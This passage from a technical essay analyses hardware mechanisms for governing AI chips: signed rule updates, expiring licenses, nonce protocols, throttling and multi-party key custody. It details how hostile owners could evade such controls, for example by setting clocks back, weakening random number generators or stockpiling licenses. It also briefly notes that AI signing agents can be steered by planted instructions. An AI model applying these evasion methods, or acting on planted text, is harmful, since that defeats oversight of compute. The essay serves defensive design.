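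Separate roles also limit the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to sign often and automatically, so it sits on an internet-connected server, where it is easiest to steal. A thief cannot use it to approve a new file, so the specification rates the risk to users from its theft as minimal.

That rating understates the risk for usage rules. Someone with the timestamp key can keep signing new statements that the old snapshot is still the latest. This would harm an ordinary user, but a hostile owner wants to keep the old rules and would pay for the key.

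### Uptane's second repository

The Update Framework suits a publisher that offers everyone the same files. A carmaker needs to send different software to different cars, and an automated server has to choose which software each car gets. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could either customize updates on demand or limit the harm from a stolen key, but not both.

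Uptane uses two repositories. People control the Image repository and use offline keys to sign information about every available release. The Director repository is an automated service with online keys. It specifies, by serial number, what each unit should install. The vehicle's main update computer accepts a release only if both repositories list the same hash and length for it.

The same division would suit AI chips. Offline keys could approve release 8 for a whole chip model, while an online server assigned it to particular chips according to their owner or country. Someone who stole only the server's key could choose among approved releases but could not add one. Uptane also recommends that both repositories sign a release counter and a hardware identifier, so that a thief with the Director's key can't install an older release or one for the wrong hardware.

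The Uptane standard lets weaker computers in a car perform "partial verification", in which they check only the Director's list. An accelerator should not do this, because an attacker who stole one online key could then give it false instructions. If some of the accelerator's components are too simple for the full check, a stronger processor would have to perform it for them at every start.

### When the owner controls the network and the clock

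Most of these checks still work if the owner controls every cable. The owner cannot forge a signature, go below the fuse counter or change a hash. The protection against mixing parts also holds if the chip itself compares them.

The chip detects withheld updates by comparing an expiry date with its clock, so an owner who sets the clock back can defeat this check and keep old information valid, just as with a license. Uptane's deployment guidance points out that a clock set too far ahead also does harm, because the device mistakes valid updates for expired ones and rejects them. An owner who has promised to update could set the clock ahead to make refusal look like a technical fault.

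A chip is especially vulnerable to attacks on its clock after it has been switched off. Uptane requires each unit to get a fairly recent time from a trusted source as soon as it powers on, but if that time has to come over the network, the owner can block it.

If the clock is reliable and the chip notices that its information has expired, The Update Framework's client abandons the update and reports a possible attack. That report would help a victim, but here the person reading it is the attacker, who can ignore it. According to the specification, anyone who controls a device's communications can always deny it updates, and the response is left to the system that uses the framework. For a rule set, the only effective response is for the chip to stop doing useful work.

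Uptane and RFC 9124 also exclude physical attacks, and Uptane assumes that an attacker will not control both repositories. These limits are reasonable for the standards' own purposes, but conforming to either standard is weak evidence that a chip can resist attacks by its owner.

### Changing a number or replacing the code

Release 8 only lowers a cap from 256 to 64 chips, so it does not need to replace any code. The checking code could accept a signed message that sets the cap anywhere within a built-in range, such as 16 to 1,024 chips. Engineers can test the code across that range before the chip ships. Changing the cap needs no restart, and an auditor can review the change by reading one number. The range also limits the harm from a stolen key or a typing error, because the chip rejects a cap outside it, such as 6, even if the signature is valid.

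Regenscheid's draft requires a valid signature for updates to firmware code but makes one optional for changes to the settings that the code depends on. Those changes need the administrator's authorization and a check that the new values are well formed, for example within bounds. On an AI chip the owner is the administrator, so the cap needs a signature as well. It also needs its own protection against replay, because otherwise the owner can resend last year's message with the cap of 256.

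Replacing the checking code gives far more power than changing a number. Moran and colleagues point out that a firmware update is "by definition, remote code execution". New code can remove the range, add surveillance that nobody agreed to, or drop the license check. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change the rules for accepting later updates, so one bad approval could give away control of all later updates. This is a good reason to require more signatures for a code update than for a change to a number.

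However, updating parameters alone will not keep the rules effective for a chip's lifetime. A cap on group size works only if large training runs need many closely connected chips. If developers learn to train over slower links, the cap may not work at any value, and the authority will need code that measures something else. Designers could try to avoid code updates by making the parameters very expressive, perhaps with a small language for writing rules, but at some point such a parameter becomes a program and should receive the same scrutiny as code.

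### Recovery without a way around the rules

Some updates will fail in ways the trial does not catch. Release 8 might work for 30 days and then crash on every chip that installed it, after the counters have blocked a return to release 7. Regenscheid's draft therefore calls for a recovery mechanism that survives an attack on the main firmware, with an authentic recovery image that the device protects separately or can fetch from elsewhere.

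Any recovery feature could also be used to escape usage rules. The clearest example is the draft's "secure local update", which lets someone install firmware without the usual signature check if they prove they are physically present by pressing a button or moving a jumper on the board. Remote malware can't do either, so this requirement protects well against it. But according to the draft, the feature leaves the device open to rogue administrators and others with physical access. In a hostile owner's data center, everyone in the building has that access, so a governed chip should not have this feature.

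A reset to factory settings can also bring back old rules, though this danger is less obvious. The draft requires recovery code to be able to restore a device's settings to their factory defaults, which helps when someone has corrupted them. But if a chip left the factory with a cap of 1,024, a reset would undo every later reduction. To prevent this, either the defaults would have to be at least as strict as any rule the authority might later impose, or the chip would have to stay idle after a reset until it received current settings.

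Old recovery images cause similar trouble. The draft calls for protection against unauthorized recovery to a vulnerable earlier version, and warns that restoring the version an attacker has just broken can start a cycle of attack and recovery. The recovery image on a governed chip must therefore be checked against the same fuse counter as everything else. But increasing the counter can then disable the recovery image just when a faulty release makes it necessary. The chip should install and test a new recovery image before it blows the fuse.

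The owner can corrupt the storage on purpose, so designers should assume that the owner can enter recovery mode at will. The safest recovery mode only receives an update, checks it as strictly as usual, and keeps the AI circuits switched off until the update is running. The drawback is that if a faulty release stops ten thousand chips belonging to an honest owner, they stay stopped until the authority signs a repair, which the owner cannot speed up.

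## Expiring licenses that make an unwilling owner update

Publishing release 8, which lowers the cap on connected chips from 256 to 64, does not affect an owner who keeps running release 7. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough if a chip only has to prove which rules it follows, because its attestation report identifies the version. Making the chip follow the new rules requires more than voluntary updates. An "off" signal does not solve this because, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out, it cannot reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown location.

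The usual way to make an unwilling owner update is to have the chip run only while it holds an unexpired license. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each license also specifies the lowest rule version it works with. After publishing version 8, the authority issues only licenses that require version 8 or higher. A chip still on version 7 halts when its old license runs out, and can't use a new one until the owner installs version 8.

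However, release 7 itself has to compare the version numbers, so the new license requirement has no effect if a bug in that release lets the owner skip the license check. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the license check in a small piece of code or circuitry, separate from the rules and simple enough to test thoroughly. The off-switch paper puts the license check in hardware, but its circuits don't check rule versions, so the authority would have to see attested proof of an update before renewing a license.

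### Petrie's firmware license

Petrie published a detailed minimal design in 2024. His license is a small signed file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows (10¹⁵ in his example), the ID of the chip, and an ID for the license itself. It has no minimum version, but a fourth field could hold one. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its storage for an unused license. Ideally it can store several, so that work is not interrupted.
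2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance), and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
3. If no license passes, it reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, it records the license ID in secure memory and then adds the allowance to a usage meter.
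5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

In step 4, the chip must record the ID before doing any work. Otherwise, an owner could let the chip do some work, cut the power before it recorded the ID, and use the same license again.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. That is enough for a scheme that only switches chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or to other chips, and energy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, so that training runs above a certain scale need renewed approval.

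At 1.7 GHz, 10¹⁵ cycles take about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A chip running continuously for five years would need 268 such licenses.

### Remembering which licenses are used up

The chip has to retain the highest license ID it has used when the power is off. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, as for the firmware version counter. If each license uses up one fuse and the chip has 100 spare, each license has to last about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, for the chip to have a five-year life. With only 30 fuses, each license would have to last 61 days.

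Those figures assume that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's design, the meter loses its value when the power goes off, so the owner loses the rest of the license and needs a new one. A chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 fuses in 23 months, even if each license was meant to last longer than a week.

Preserving the meter's value would avoid this waste. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that powers the chip just long enough to save the value to flash memory, perhaps combined with hourly backups. With hourly backups alone, an owner could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power and get the unrecorded time back. The chip could prevent this by counting a full hour as used at the next start. An honest owner would then lose at most an hour of use in a crash, rather than 18 days. But the saved value must be in memory the owner can't rewrite, and existing chips may have little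 of it.

### A new request for every license

For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that the chip ask for permission each time it starts, and include random data in the request. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, develops this idea into a full protocol, which each of the chip's thousands of security blocks carries out separately:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
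2. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits.
3. The chip exports the nonce, and the owner passes it to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce, which the owner returns to the block.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

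An old license fails because the block now accepts only a license with a different nonce. The block therefore needs no record of past licenses, and cutting the power only resets its allowance to zero.

Random numbers can repeat, however. If all the blocks trust the same key, a nonce that matches any earlier one, on any chip, would let an attacker reuse that license. The paper assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years. That makes

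10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licenses.

The paper gives 36 × 10¹² nonces, about ten times the correct figure of 3.65 × 10¹². Dividing the correct figure by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁶ that a new nonce matches an old one, compared with the paper's 10⁻²⁵, and both are negligible. The chance that any two of the 3.65 × 10¹² nonces match is higher, but still only about 2 in 100 trillion.

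A weakened random number generator is a more realistic danger, since the owner controls the chip's voltage and temperature. Suppose the owner could leave only 30 unpredictable bits in the output of one block's generator, and had saved a year's worth of licenses, 730 in all, under those conditions. On average, an old nonce would reappear after about 1.5 million attempts. At one attempt per second, this would take 17 days and gain only half a day of use. At a thousand per second, it would take 25 minutes. Blocks should therefore limit how fast they produce nonces. The paper also suggests combining several sources of randomness.

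Another variant in the paper needs no randomness. Its nonce consists of a permanent block ID and a count of the licenses used. Antifuses, tiny elements that a high voltage permanently connects, store the count. Daily licenses for five years would require about 2,000 of them. An attacker might disable the voltage source to stop the count from rising, so the block should confirm that the count has changed before granting any allowance.

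The paper also describes a block that uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each nonce selects 50 of them that the license must contain. After about 100 licenses, an owner could know half the secret bits. The paper estimates that forging a license would then take 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one per second. That estimate is correct only if the attacker always faces 25 unknown bits, and an attacker who can get a new nonce after each wrong guess will sometimes face far fewer. The average chance of success per attempt is then (3/4)⁵⁰, so a forgery would take about 1.8 million attempts, or 20 days. Using 20,000 secret bits would raise the time to roughly 500 years.

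### How the two designs handle evasion

The firmware design and the main off-switch design rely on different defenses:

| What the owner tries | Firmware license (2024) | Off-switch with nonces (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a license twice | Secure memory records the highest license ID used | Each new request has a different nonce |
| Copying a license to another chip | The license names one device ID, which must be hard to change | The other chip is waiting for different nonces |
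| Saving licenses for later | The regulator asks for attested proof of use before issuing more | A license fits only the current nonce, and a power cut makes it useless |
| Tampering with the meter | The chip compares several meters and cancels the remaining allowance if they disagree | Every block keeps its own count |
| Cutting the power | The chip has already recorded the license as used | The allowance returns to zero |

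The off-switch doesn't fully protect against smuggling, because a random nonce doesn't show which chip produced it. An owner with both approved and smuggled chips could leave approved chips idle and submit nonces from the smuggled ones instead. The blocks in the main design have no secret key to sign requests with, which the paper counts as an advantage because an attacker has no secret to extract. The authority could limit each customer's total number of licenses, but to assign them to particular chips it would need signed requests or the variant with permanent block IDs.

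The nonce protocol doesn't completely prevent stockpiling either. Each license adds to the allowance, so an owner who obtained several quickly could build up a balance on a chip that stayed powered. To prevent this, the authority would have to space out its approvals, or the blocks would have to cap the balance.

An owner could also attack the mechanisms that depend on the meter, rather than the meter itself. Petrie considers workloads that avoid triggering the usage check and attacks that disable the halting mechanism. He recommends tying the check to an operation the chip must perform often. The off-switch applies this idea more strictly, because each block performs a necessary part of the computation. Its designers would still have to audit the chip's layout to make sure no useful path bypasses the blocks.

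### How long an owner can ignore a new rule

If the authority stops issuing licenses that work with release 7, an owner can keep running it until the current license and any spares run out. If each license lasts L days and the owner has s spares, the longest delay is (s + 1) × L days of running time. For 18-day licenses, this is 18 days with no spares and 90 days with four.

In 91 days, ten thousand H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at the peak 8-bit rate that Petrie and Aarne give for the chip. For comparison, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs achieve well below the peak rate, but an owner who expected a restriction might still finish training a large model before it took effect.

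Shorter licenses reduce how long an owner can delay an update, but they make an outage at the licensing service more harmful. The chip can't distinguish a failed service from a regulator's refusal to renew or a cable the owner has unplugged. A hostile owner can therefore delay an update for at least as long as the longest outage that every chip can survive. If chips kept running through a ten-day outage, for example, any owner could gain ten days by cutting the connection.

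How often owners renew also affects how much an outage costs them. Suppose a million chips have seven-day licenses that owners renew only when they run out, with expiry dates spread evenly over the week. A one-day outage would stop a seventh of the chips by the time it ended. If an hour on one chip is worth $2 (an invented figure), the lost time would cost about $3.4 million. With one-day licenses, every chip would stop at some point during the outage, and the loss would be $24 million.

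If owners renewed the seven-day licenses daily, and each new license replaced the old one instead of adding to it, every chip would have at least six days left when an outage began. A one-day outage would then leave every chip licensed, and a hostile owner could still delay an update by no more than seven days. Frequently renewing a moderately long license is clearly better than using very short licenses. But daily renewals for five years would use more than 1,800 fuses if each used one, so this approach needs nonces, a trusted clock or a much larger secure memory than Petrie expects current chips to have.

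The off-switch paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep running if the licensing service goes down. It also recommends emergency delivery by satellite link or on physical storage devices. But its blocks lose any remaining allowance when they lose power. If a data center has a power cut while the licensing service is down, its chips can't restart without emergency delivery. In the 2024 design, spare licenses stored on site would let them restart, but a hostile owner could also use those spares to delay an update.

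NVIDIA already makes this kind of compromise for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one physical GPU. According to NVIDIA, a licensed machine that loses contact with the license server keeps full performance for seven days by default. A machine that never obtained a license runs normally for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, the 20 minutes start when the machine boots and the graphics driver loads. Starting at full performance is convenient for paying customers, but on a governed chip it would let a hostile owner get another 20 minutes with each restart. Another weakness for this use is that NVIDIA enforces the limits in software.

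Licensing can cause shortages even when nobody is trying to cheat. NVIDIA (2025) warns that virtual machines that shut down abruptly don't return their licenses, which stay reserved for seven days. Test environments that create and discard many machines can therefore run out of licenses. NVIDIA suggests shortening the borrowing period.

Intel's program for licensing built-in processor features, which O'Gara and colleagues cited as a precedent, appears to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025. Customers had objected to paying extra to activate circuits already inside processors they had bought. This suggests that buyers may resist such licenses, but it is little evidence of whether the licenses are secure.

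### Clocks and cycle counters

A budget of clock cycles doesn't run out while the chip is off. Running a chip at half its usual speed could make an 18-day license last 36 days. An owner who expected a restriction could leave chips idle for months to save their cycles for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

A real-time clock, which keeps calendar time, would let a license expire on a fixed date whether or not the owner used it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend such clocks to counter stockpiling. They also propose a battery inside the protected enclosure so that active monitoring can continue through restarts, shipping and storage.

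A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million would be wrong by less than an hour after five years, so keeping accurate time is easier than preventing tampering. The owner might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply. Slowing it by 10% would stretch a seven-day license to 7.8 days, but stopping it would make the license permanent. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could erase its licensing or identity keys if its sensors detect an anomaly. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would lose those keys too, so canceling the current license seems a better first response.

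If the battery fails, the chip should stay locked until it receives the correct time in a signed message that contains a new nonce. Otherwise the owner could replay an old message to set the clock back.

The safest license would have both a cycle budget and an expiry date, and end when it reached either limit. Leaving the chip idle would not postpone the expiry date, and an owner who slowed the calendar clock would still have to defeat the cycle meter to keep the chip running.

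### Sites without an internet connection

Licensing can still work in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. In Petrie's 2024 design, the operator collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the regulator, perhaps by email from another computer. Someone can then carry the licenses in on physical media.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode could deliver frequent licenses without letting secrets out. This suits the 2024 design, because the regulator can prepare numbered licenses in advance, but not the main off-switch protocol, in which nonces have to leave the site.

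The off-switch paper puts the outgoing data at roughly 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that air-gapped sites may worry about leaks. If that is the figure for one chip, ten thousand chips would send out about 100 megabytes per renewal. Random nonces look like encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the files could not tell whether someone had replaced some nonces with encrypted stolen data. A single transfer of that size could hold a lot of source code and many passwords, but not the weights of a large model.

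Blocks that use a counter avoid this problem, because the authority can work out the next nonce itself and send a matching license through a diode. But an owner could save up licenses by leaving chips idle, and the usage reports that would reveal this can't leave through the diode. A site that lets no data out therefore needs a trusted clock in its chips or regular visits from inspectors.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

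An expired license can restrict a chip without shutting it down completely. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* describes unlicensed virtual GPUs that display at most three frames per second and can't use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general-purpose computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could restrict a single capability, such as memory transfers.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to slow AI workloads through the memory system while affecting other programs less. They used a detailed simulator to model an NVIDIA A100 running language models. The simulation covered both prefill, when the model processes a prompt, and decode, when it generates text one piece at a time. They reduced different memory resources in steps to an eighth of normal, or increased delays up to eightfold. They selected four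 controls, which caused these performance losses at the strongest setting:

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Time to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache (fast memory shared across the chip) | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 cycles |
| Slower response from the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | not reported |
| Less data per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
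| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 cycles |

At the A100's 1.41 GHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, so the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds is roughly a thousand times too long. Each control would add at most about 10,700 flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits), a negligible number on a GPU. Six programs unrelated to language models generally slowed much less than the targeted workloads, except for one physics simulation that relied heavily on local memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

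These results make selective slowing plausible, but they don't show that it would constrain a hostile developer. The simulations covered the use of finished models, not training. Training involves large matrix multiplications too, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow it as well, but nobody has measured by how much. A single control may leave one type of work almost unaffected. Shrinking the L2 cache, for example, would still let a model generate text at 97% of its normal speed. The authority would need to combine controls, but Ma and colleagues found that most pairs slow the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits.

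An 80% slowdown would make ten thousand chips about as useful as two thousand. A 90-day training run would take 450 days, but the owner could still finish it. Slowing therefore works better as a grace period before a shutdown than as the only penalty. Suppose chips run at full speed for seven days after their last renewal, then at 20% speed for another 30 days, and then stop. An owner who refuses an update would get the equivalent of 13 days of full-speed work. An honest owner cut off by an outage would have 37 days to restore the connection before the chips stop. A plain 37-day license would give both owners 37 days at full speed.

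Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal rule set to which owners could always return. In one version, the accelerator would run in a slowed mode without eventually shutting down. If this mode is too fast, owners lose little by ignoring new rules. If it is too slow, it gives them little protection against abusive updates. Security flaws in this mode would also be hard to fix, because an owner who found one could stay in the mode and never install the fix.

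## Who holds the signing keys and how many must agree

If a chip runs only with a current license, whoever can sign licenses decides whether it runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, therefore treats the holder of the license key as the real governing authority. That holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent (a neutral party that keeps the key for others) or a group of representatives who must act together. A signed rule set usually depends on other keys too, and their holders can have more power.

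### Three kinds of keys and what a thief could do with them

The manufacturer uses its firmware key to approve the code that runs on the chip. The regulator uses its license key to approve a period of use. Holders of rule keys approve changes to the rules, and several governments may each hold one of these keys.

| Key | What a thief could do | What happens if the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware key | Replace the checking code and so remove every rule | The manufacturer can't repair the firmware |
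| License key | Keep any chip that trusts the key running, under old rules if the owner prefers them | Chips stop as their licenses run out |
| Enough rule keys to approve a change | Loosen the rules, or tighten them to stop a rival's chips | The rules stay as they are |

If the manufacturer's firmware checks the signatures on rule changes, whoever holds the firmware key can override the other keys, as with Petrie's firmware license. Even if nine governments all had to approve every rule change, the scheme would still depend on how well one company guards the firmware key. A separate guarantee processor avoids this if the governments must also sign its firmware.

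The keys also differ in how often their holders use them. Governments might change the rules four times a year, so their officials can travel to a vault to sign. Licenses require an automated server, because a million chips that renew daily need about 12 licenses per second. For the same number of chips, the off-switch design, with a thousand security blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, would need about 23,000 per second, unless one signature could cover many nonces.

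### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that creates a private key, signs files with it on request and never releases it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends certified modules and strict control over who can enter the rooms where they are kept. An intruder on the regulator's network might still send signing requests to the module, but only until someone disconnects the module, whereas a thief with a copy of the key could keep signing for years.

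An intruder with brief access to the signing module may be able to sign years of licenses in advance, depending on the kind of license. In the 2024 firmware design, a chip needs 268 licenses of 6.8 days each to run for five years, so ten thousand chips need 2.68 million. A module that makes a thousand signatures per second could sign them all in 45 minutes. Nonces prevent this, because an intruder can't sign a license for a nonce that the chip hasn't generated yet. A regulator that uses numbered licenses should have the module itself limit how many it signs each day.

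The module also can't verify that a request is legitimate. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines AI agents that sign software for their operators. Once a signing session is open, the hardware can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one that an attacker planted in text the agent read. An automated license server has the same weakness if someone corrupts its list of approved customers.

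### The signed driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit

In 2021 NVIDIA signed the wrong file, with no attacker involved. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the company would halve the speed at which its new RTX 3060 graphics card mined cryptocurrency, so that more of the cards would go to gamers. NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing the limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

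The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. By mid-March, some owners were mining Ethereum at full speed with 470.05, a driver NVIDIA had released to developers and testers. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card accepted the driver because it was a genuine NVIDIA release with a valid signature. A company spokesman confirmed to TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). NVIDIA withdrew it, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date.

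The failure was partial. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith reports that some other checks still worked, such as one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

Protecting the key better would have made no difference. NVIDIA could have signed development drivers with a separate key that retail cards didn't trust, or measured a retail card's mining speed before signing. A second required signature would have helped only if the second signer had tested the driver. For usage rules, the equivalent test would be to run forbidden workloads on an ordinary chip and confirm that the new release stops them.

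### Working keys and the 2022 certificate theft

An issuer can limit the harm from a stolen key by giving the key a short lifetime. The chip permanently trusts a root key, which the issuer keeps in a module with no network connection. Once a month, officials use the root key to sign a certificate authorizing a working key to sign licenses until a certain date. The license server uses only the working key. The chip checks the root signature on the certificate, then the date, then the working key's signature on the license.

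Suppose someone steals a working key whose certificate expires in 20 days, and each chip accepts only one license at a time, for at most seven days. The thief can keep chips running for up to 27 days. This limit holds only if the owner can't set the clock back and the chip rejects expired certificates.

Windows accepted certificates stolen from NVIDIA when criminals used them to sign malware. NVIDIA learned of the intrusion on February 23, 2022, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). An extortion group called Lapsus$ then leaked some of the company's files, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018.

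ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explains why NVIDIA's two leaked certificates still worked after they expired. Once a certificate issued after July 29, 2015 expires, Windows accepts a driver signed with it only if the signature has a trusted timestamp. Windows exempts older certificates, and both of NVIDIA's qualified. Within days of the leak, researchers found remote-access programs and the hacking tool Mimikatz with NVIDIA signatures.

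These keys signed Windows software, not GPU firmware, so the case is not a precedent for breaking a GPU's secure boot. It shows that an expiry date is useless if the device makes exceptions to it. It also suggests that an issuer should destroy each working key when it expires, since the key then has little legitimate use and a thief may find a device that still accepts it.

Lapsus$ also targeted the mining limit itself. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes how the attacker demanded that a technology company, identifiable from the footnotes as NVIDIA, remove the limit through an update. When that failed, the attacker offered to sell a way around it for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. Lapsus$ had teenage members and no known state backing. The groups in the review got into companies by methods such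 as bribing employees and finding administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet. Evading a limit on AI chips would be worth far more, and would attract better-funded attackers.

### Backups and separate keys for batches of chips

An attacker might prefer to destroy a license key. In the main off-switch design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so nobody can replace it. If every copy of the private key were destroyed, no one could license those chips again. For a million chips worth $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 billion.

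*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several distant places. Each full backup is also another target for thieves. The regulator could instead split the backup among three sites so that any two can restore the key. The key would then survive a fire at one site, and a thief who broke into only one site could not recover it.

The same paper suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 5% of them. The benefit disappears if the same module holds all 20 keys and the same employees can use them. Separate keys cost more in this design because the factory would have to change at least one mask for each batch. Writing the key into fuses after manufacture would be cheaper, but the paper suggests fixed circuitry because it is harder to misconfigure, whether by accident or on purpose.

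### Separate signatures or shares of one key

Under k-of-n approval, at least k of n named parties must sign a change before the chip accepts it. In the simplest version, each party has its own key, and the chip stores all n public keys and counts valid signatures.

The alternative is a threshold signature. The parties hold shares of a single private key, and any k of them can jointly produce one ordinary signature. In a common method, each share is a point on a line or curve. To require two parties, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key, then gives each party a different point on the line. Any two points are enough to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require k parties, the line is replaced by the curve of a polynomial of degree k − 1. The parties can sign by calculating with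 their shares, without ever assembling the key. They can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

A threshold signature would suit existing chips, which may be able to check only one signature from one key. But the chip can't identify which parties signed. With separate signatures, anyone can see who approved a change, and each government can choose its own equipment. Petrie and Aarne note that a party's signature proves that it signed. Proving that a party did not sign is much harder, and would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key.

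Threshold signing is also harder with quantum-resistant schemes than with ECDSA, for which efficient methods exist. In ML-DSA, the signer combines a secret with fresh random numbers, runs checks on whether the result could leak information about the key, and starts again if it could. Kao (2026) explains in *TALUS* that one of these checks depends on a secret vector that no party has in full. Earlier schemes therefore made the parties perform the check together on every attempt, which took many rounds of messages. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that when 9 to 32 parties had to sign, no earlier scheme combined practical success rates with signatures of the standard size and format.

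For a treaty, separate signatures look clearly better than threshold signatures. Three ML-DSA-87 signatures total less than 14 kilobytes, a trivial addition to a firmware file. Threshold signatures are more useful within one institution, for instance to split a license key among several automated servers.

### How flexHEG counts approvals

Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for k-of-n approval with separate signatures:

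1. The chip computes the SHA-256 hash of the proposed firmware file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer's name in its list of authorized signers. It skips any name that is not on the list or that it has already counted.
3. It uses that signer's public key to check the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, it counts the signer.
4. It repeats this for the remaining signatures. It accepts the file as soon as it has counted k signers, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

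The algorithm checks only who approved the file. The signed file must therefore include the version number, chip model and expiry date, and other code must check them before installation.

An expiry date also prevents a thief from completing the approval of an abandoned draft. Suppose release 9 needs signatures from three of five governments, and two sign a draft before negotiations collapse. Their signatures remain valid, so years later a thief with one other government's key could complete the approval, unless the draft has expired or the chip's version counter has passed it.

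Step 2 detects duplicate names but not duplicate keys. If the list contained the same public key under two names, its holder could cast two votes by submitting the same signature twice. The chip should reject any list with a repeated key.

### The arithmetic of three out of five

Suppose five parties each hold a key, and each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. An attacker who needs three keys succeeds with probability

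10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keys are stolen. The same calculation applies to deadlock. If each signer instead has a 5% chance of being unavailable, three or more are unavailable with probability 0.12%, and the remaining signers can't approve anything.

Raising k makes theft less likely to succeed and deadlock more likely:

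| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures are for one year. If nobody notices the thefts and the keys never change, the chance that a thief has accumulated at least three keys after eight years is about 21%. Replacing every party's key each year lowers that chance to about 0.9%. Regular replacement therefore matters at least as much as the choice between three and four signatures.

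The attacker may also be one of the signers. A government that wants to lift the restrictions on its own chips already has one key and needs only two of the other four. Its chance of stealing them in a year is 1.4%, twelve times an outsider's chance of stealing the three it would need.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that keys are compromised independently. If all five parties buy the same model of security module, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the risk under three-of-five approval rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures still leaves it at 1%. Using modules from different suppliers would help more than requiring more signatures.

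Having several signers under the same government is worse. If the five signers are a regulator, a chipmaker and a laboratory in one country, plus two foreign agencies, that country's government may be able to order the three domestic signers to sign or refuse. Since a change needs three of the five signatures, that government could approve or block any change alone.

### Changing the signers

Chips may outlast the governments or agencies that first approve their rules, so updates may have to replace the signers as well as the rules. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, calls for a "quorum to change the quorum". One country could then start a scheme alone and later share control with others without making new chips.

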